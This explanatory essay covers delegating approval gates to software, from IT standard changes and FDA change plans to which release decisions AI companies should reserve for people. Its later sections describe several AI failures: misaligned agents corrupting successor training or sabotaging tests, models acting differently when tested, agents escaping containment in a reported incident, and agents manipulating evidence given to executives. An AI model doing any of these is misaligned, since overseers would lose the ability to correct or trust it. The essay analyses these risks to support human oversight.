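IT departments have long let routine changes through without approving each one. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, calls these standard changes. Metro State's *Change Enablement* describes them as low-risk changes that follow a documented procedure and don't need a new assessment each time.

Virginia Tech calls its version a routine change. The person responsible for the affected computers must first approve the procedure, based on a written risk assessment, and should see it thoroughly tested. Authorised staff or software can then use it whenever necessary, but each use must leave a record. Under the University of North Dakota's *IT Change Management Practice*, software approves standard changes automatically, but staff must first get the type of change approved through the ordinary process.

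Virginia Tech's risk assessment has six questions, including how many users the change affects, what happens if it fails, and whether staff can test it and reverse it. Each answer scores from one to three, and the highest score sets the overall risk. A change that scores one on five questions and three on the sixth is therefore high-risk, although its average score is only 1.3. This is a good rule for any gate, because affecting few people doesn't make up for being impossible to undo.

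High-risk changes can't become routine. They need approval from the person responsible for the system and from the change advisory board. If a routine change has an unexpected effect, staff must review what happened, and the review should look for the cause and recommend improvements to the procedure. According to its *Standard on IT Change Management*, the University of North Carolina's board also audits standard changes, which could reveal problems that nobody reported.

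The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a stricter form of advance approval for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs new permission before making a significant change to such a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) allows the manufacturer to submit a plan for future changes together with the device instead. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again.

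The plan describes each change, the method for making and testing it, and its benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer that wanted to retrain its software on new scans would state in advance how it will collect the scans, keep the test data separate from the training data, and measure performance. It would also state what result counts as a pass.

If the retrained software fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't make the change. It may test again only if the cause was unrelated to the plan, which makes it harder to keep testing until something passes by luck. A significant change that isn't in the plan, or that departs from the agreed method, will probably need a new application. Most changes to the plan itself probably will too, so the manufacturer can't simply lower its own pass mark.

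Both schemes work because people can describe the cases in advance. Virginia Tech accepts a procedure as routine only if it varies little from one use to the next, apart from its settings. Installing the same patch on another server meets that condition, and renewing a supplier's contract on unchanged terms might. Choosing a new supplier doesn't, because suppliers differ in ways that nobody has listed.

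For the other cases, an organisation can still set the process in advance without deciding the outcome. AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud* distinguishes a standard change from a change model, which ITIL defines as a repeatable way of handling a particular type of change. A model for new suppliers could specify which documents they must provide and who reviews them, and leave the decision to a person.

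### Handing over a gate in stages

A company that wants a system to approve software subscription renewals should first write a mandate specific enough for a stranger to apply. For example, the system might be allowed to approve renewals that cost less than €10,000 a year, on unchanged terms, from suppliers that passed a security review in the past 12 months. Its approvals could total no more than €200,000 a month. It would send all other renewals to a buyer and would have no power to refuse any. A mandate to "review renewals" would be too vague, because nobody could later tell whether the system had exceeded its authority.

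The company then needs test files that are sound, defective, incomplete or contradictory, and some that fall outside the mandate. Canale suggests changing one fact at a time. The answer should change if the security review in a file becomes 13 months old, but not if two fields swap places.

Next, the system reviews real renewals alongside the buyers, but its answers have no effect and the buyers shouldn't see them. Suppose the system and the buyers disagree on 30 of 600 renewals. A senior buyer examines those 30 without knowing who gave which answer, and finds that the system was right in 18 and the buyers in 12.

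The system therefore made at least 12 mistakes. It may have made more, because the buyers and the system could have missed the same problem in some of the other 570 files. The senior buyer should also examine a random sample of those. This stage takes extra work, as Canale points out, and can't show how suppliers will behave once they know that software approves renewals.

If the results meet a standard the company set beforehand, the system can start approving a small part of the class, such as renewals below €1,000. The company could delay each approval for a day so that a buyer can still cancel it. It should raise the limit only after checking enough approvals at the current one. If the company removes difficult renewals from the mandate after seeing the system fail on them, it should also report that the system now handles a narrower range of renewals.

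Once the system is approving renewals, auditors need to re-examine a random sample of them, including ones the system was sure about. IRCC compares its tools' results with applications that get a full human review, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

The company should also decide in advance what will stop the system. One approval outside the mandate should be enough, since it means the limits don't work. An ordinary mistake should count towards an error rate instead, or the system would stop every week. Canale would also act when a finding lacks supporting evidence, when the system loses track of an unfinished condition, or when a necessary data source fails.

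A stop condition is only credible if someone can do the work afterwards. Suppose a company gets 1,000 renewals a month, each takes half an hour to review, and it has kept enough buyers for 120 hours of reviews a month. If it stops the system, the buyers can handle 240 renewals, and 760 will be waiting by the end of the month. The manager who has to order the stop will know this, and may judge the errors to be less serious as a result. The company can keep more buyers, arrange temporary help, or extend existing subscriptions for a month while it investigates.

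People also need a way to challenge the results. A supplier that loses a renewal should be able to ask for a review by someone who can change the decision. Suppliers won't appeal mistaken approvals, so employees who use the software should be able to report a problem with an approved supplier. The report should reopen the supplier's file.

Finally, the company must repeat the tests when the model, the policy or the source of the facts changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* similarly requires departments to update their impact assessments when a system's functions or scope change. If a vendor supplies the model, the contract should require notice of any replacement, because otherwise the company won't know whether its test results still apply.

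Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a gradual loss of accuracy. If the company accepts any update that is at most one percentage point less accurate than its predecessor, the system could lose five points over five updates and pass every time. The FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both the original and the latest version.

### When the system doesn't answer

A case should not go through because the software timed out, lost its connection or returned an unfinished form, since none of these is a decision. DeepSeek's placeholder "go" in Canale's benchmark was a mistake of this kind.

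A timeout shouldn't become a refusal either, especially where waiting harms the applicant. The case should get a separate status, such as "not decided", with a named person responsible for it and a deadline. That person needs the facts the system already found, because otherwise the review has to start again.

If the system sends a purchase order and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, a second attempt may duplicate the purchase, so the system should first check whether the order went through. If the first attempt failed because the mandate didn't cover the purchase, retrying won't give the system the authority to buy.

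Some laws treat silence as approval to prevent officials from delaying applications indefinitely. The EU's Services Directive generally treats an authorisation as granted if the authority misses its deadline, although countries can make exceptions in the public interest. Where such a rule applies, the system must pass unanswered cases to an official early enough for a proper review before they are approved by default.

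### Three gates

Suppose a homeowner submits a complete application to build a single-storey garage on an ordinary plot. The system should be able to approve it if the law allows, because the rules concern measurements such as height and distance from the boundary, and official maps show whether the plot is in a flood zone. An inspector will also visit before the garage is finished.

The system shouldn't refuse the application. If the drawing puts the garage ten centimetres too close to the boundary, the homeowner may have mistyped a number or may qualify for an exemption, and an official can find out in a few minutes. If a document is missing, the system can ask for it and keep the application open.

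Auditors should check their random sample of permits within days of approval, because a mistaken permit gets more expensive to correct as building proceeds. The authority can ask for a new drawing before work starts, but once the walls are up, the homeowner may have to demolish them.

A manager should still decide whether to accept the risk of using the payroll supplier with unfinished recovery instructions. The system can find the defect, check whether the mandate permits anyone to accept it, and draft a condition. If she accepts the risk, the system can enforce her condition by blocking the switch-over until it has evidence that the supplier has finished the instructions.

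This boundary could move with experience. Suppose managers have reviewed 30 suppliers with unfinished instructions, accepted 29 on the same condition, and refused the other because it had never tested its backups. The company could then approve in advance any supplier whose instructions are unfinished but whose backups have passed a test.

Before doing so, it should check whether the 29 suppliers finished their instructions and whether any had an outage, because the managers' agreement doesn't prove they were right. Software can apply such a rule. In one of Canale's test projects, Gemini found unfinished operating instructions, checked its mandate, and approved the project on condition that the instructions were approved before launch, while keeping the defect on record.

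The system should be able to stop the release of a new version of the infusion-pump software but not authorise it. A wrong dose can kill a patient before anyone reverses the update. The manufacturer may release only six versions a year, far too few to show that the system's error rate is low enough. Automatic approval would save perhaps only a few days of engineers' time.

The engineer who authorises the release needs the original test results and enough time to question them, and a second engineer should examine them independently.

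Even here, advance approval can move part of the boundary. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software updates a medical device automatically, and suggests manufacturers set clear limits on what the updates may change. An update within an authorised plan could then go out without an engineer's signature, because engineers and the regulator would already have examined the change, the tests and the pass mark. An update that adds a new way of calculating doses would still need an engineer's signature.

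Engineers also need to hear about some blocked releases immediately. If the new version fixes a fault that is already giving patients the wrong dose, keeping the old one is no longer safe. The system should still block a version that failed its tests, but it should alert the engineer on duty, who can tell hospitals to stop using the affected pumps while the team finds a solution.

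## Which go/no-go decisions at AI companies should stay with people?

At the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, AI agents already do much of the work of building and testing new models. By contrast, the software that tests an infusion pump doesn't help design the next pump. If AI companies also let agents approve new models, an agent could share the faults of the model it reviews and help pass them on to later models.

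Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, call this a misalignment cycle. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. In the cycle, a misaligned agent influences the training of the next model or undermines the tests meant to catch the problem, and the next model does the same for its own successor. They predict this cycle but describe no completed example. Britain's AI Security Institute tests for the possibility. Its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* warns that models which misbehave while doing safety research could make later models less safe, perhaps in ways that are hard to detect.

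Accuracy tests are less reassuring at this gate than at others. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 95% of the flaws that engineers plant in test models. If the reviewer's own work on the new model introduced a real flaw, the reviewer probably has that flaw too. Its record on planted flaws can't show whether it would report this one. Models also increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

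### The decisions at stake

Pistillo and colleagues divide what AI companies can delegate into work, review of that work, and decision-making. Decision-making includes choosing research directions and authorising steps that would do severe or lasting harm if they were mistaken. Their examples are starting a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside the company, releasing it to the public, and weakening oversight of agents.

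These decisions differ in how easily a company can correct a mistake. It can withdraw a public model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded. Internal deployment gets less attention, although it may give a model access to the code and training of its successors. Weakening oversight may be the hardest mistake to correct, because the company is then less likely to notice the mistake.

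A training run can put more than money at risk. In a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got past restrictions meant to contain them. OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. That would require a gate during training as well as before release.

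### What the delegation figures count

Pistillo and colleagues find that AI companies have delegated decision-making least, and that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Companies have delegated the work itself furthest, with Anthropic's model Claude writing more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

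Their summary goes further than that finding. It reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026, and concludes that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The figure doesn't support this conclusion, because on Anthropic's scale "AI leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the output. The rise therefore means that people make fewer of the small decisions along the way, which could matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that Claude authorises releases.

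The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and agents did them, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. It rated no measured part of the work as fully autonomous. The 26% is therefore largely Claude's own assessment of how much Anthropic delegates to it. Employees could check it by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

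The estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity is, if anything, too high. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts each week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People review 50 transcripts a week, which is at most one in a million (0.0001%). The 0.01% limit is higher so that it also covers OpenAI, whose figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of activity reaches a person.

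Both companies' figures cover only dedicated safety reviews, so they exclude cases where an employee reads code she asked an agent to write. Anthropic's figures are also limited to its most-used internal platform. Neither company's figures measure who authorises decisions. A chief executive could decide on every release while her staff read almost none of the transcripts, but she would then depend heavily on whatever information AI systems passed on.

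### Who approves a model today

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, staff experts draft a Risk Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two people decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

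The policy allows for the possibility that AI systems will do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment once AI can automate research. Anthropic recommends that developers then consider carefully whether those systems have manipulated key evidence. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following it alone. The recommendation could soon apply. Pistillo and colleagues cite a filing of 2 November 2026 for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company said it might soon meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

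According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents already generate some of the data and environments for testing new models, and they summarise, filter and analyse the results. The two executives hold the formal authority, but most of what they know about a new model may come from other models' reports. In Anthropic's trial, professionals in a similar position usually chose the option their agent favoured.

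Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model above the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer can publish criticism but can't block the decision, and the review can finish after the executives have approved. For a much riskier model used only internally, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish an analysis. Such a model could do a lot of work in that time, since about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026.

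There is less evidence about other companies. Pistillo and colleagues say that senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists, responsible scaling officers, and safety and security committees make the consequential decisions, but they don't match these roles to particular companies. They cite Anthropic's policy and an OpenAI statement from September 2024 for their finding that people still decide, but nothing from Google DeepMind.

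OpenAI has since set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards. Reaching such a threshold determines what protection a model needs, but someone still has to judge whether that protection is good enough.

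### A list of decisions that companies may not delegate

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a standard for what AI companies disclose. On authorisation, companies would list the decisions they reserve for people and describe any case in which an AI agent made one anyway. They would also report how often their approvers reject flawed proposals planted as a test.

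Companies could publish this information or give it to the government in confidence. Publishing the list seems clearly better, because employees and outsiders could then notice when a company departs from it, and the list reveals little about how a model works. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but it has not yet said which ones.

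Small experiments can together use as much computing power as a large training run, so the list of decisions reserved for people also needs an overall compute budget. Pistillo and colleagues propose disclosing how much computing power agents can allocate on their own. They would also flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, because a company-wide average such as 26% can hide it.

Testing top executives with planted flawed proposals will be hard. A company may make only a dozen decisions a year at that level, and a convincing sham proposal to release a model needs a whole file of test results. An executive who catches all three flawed proposals in a year could still have a true catch rate as low as 37%. The tests would work better on the staff who check parts of the file, because there are more of them. For the release decision itself, the company could have a separate team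 argue against approval, using the raw results instead of the agents' summaries.

A breach gets reported only if the company notices and admits it, so outsiders need some way to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how limited such a check can be. METR, an independent evaluator, could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, a reason that would rarely justify hiding who approved a release.

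Apollo Research has tested AI monitors made by Anthropic and OpenAI, and it announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It could gain work from rules that require more outside testing. A list of decisions reserved for people would be useful no matter who did the testing.

### The case from speed and competition

Human approval accounts for a larger share of development time as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose developing a model takes 100 days, including five for senior approvals. Dropping the approvals would make development about 5% faster. But if agents did the rest of the work ten times as fast, the other 95 days would shrink to 9.5, and dropping the approvals would make development about 50% faster.

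Waiting for people already delays work at Anthropic. Claude sessions there spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to a company study that Pistillo and colleagues cite, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. But these delays come from everyday work. A company could let agents make thousands of small decisions and still keep a dozen large ones for its executives. The executives could read the evidence as it arrives, so that their approval takes one day instead of five.

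Competition makes even a short delay harder to accept. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend that could lead to AI systems designing their own successors without people, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the company's view that an early advantage at that point could become a lasting lead. Anthropic has also changed its approach to pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In the current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

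The think tank IFP points out that slower progress could also harm the public by delaying economic growth and new cures. IFP would shift resources away from automated AI research only if that research crossed a threshold for severe risk.

These are serious arguments against long pauses, but they have little bearing on who should decide. An executive who believes that a pause would let a careless rival take the lead can weigh that and approve the model. Letting an agent approve it would save perhaps a few days, but the company would lose the assurance that someone outside the chain of models had considered the decision.

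### Could an AI reviewer do better than overloaded people?

Human approvers may provide little assurance if they have too little time or understanding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that extended use of AI erodes the skills overseers need. Anthropic has reported that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

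AI judgement is improving quickly. According to gentic.news, Anthropic's essay on self-building AI reports that the best model's proposed next step in research sessions beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Stronger models have appeared since. If a well-tested system finds more problems in a safety file than a tired executive does, leaving it out of the review would be reckless.

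The company can use that system without giving it the power to approve. It could require both a passing AI review and the executives' approval before a release. A misaligned reviewer could then delay a good model, but it couldn't release a bad one alone. It could still mislead the executives, so they need some evidence that no AI system has filtered. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend designing agents and organisations around what human overseers need, rather than giving up on human oversight.

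Decisions to stop work are different because people can be slow to make them. In one incident at OpenAI, a person began reviewing a flagged run within about 18 minutes, but the company took another two and a half hours to end it. Pistillo and colleagues include shutdowns among the decisions a company might reserve for people. That makes sense for permanent shutdowns, since a misaligned agent could use one to end safety research it had reason to obstruct. A temporary pause is easier to undo, so a system should be able to impose one immediately and leave a person to decide within hours whether the run may continue.

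Agents could also start routine experiments within a fixed budget, much as the purchasing system could approve small renewals. For now, people should decide whether to approve large training runs, new internal deployments and public releases. A better record on ordinary reviews could justify a larger budget for experiments. But it would be weak evidence for letting agents reduce their own oversight or edit the list of decisions reserved for people, because an agent trying to gain more freedom would also have reason to build up a good record first.
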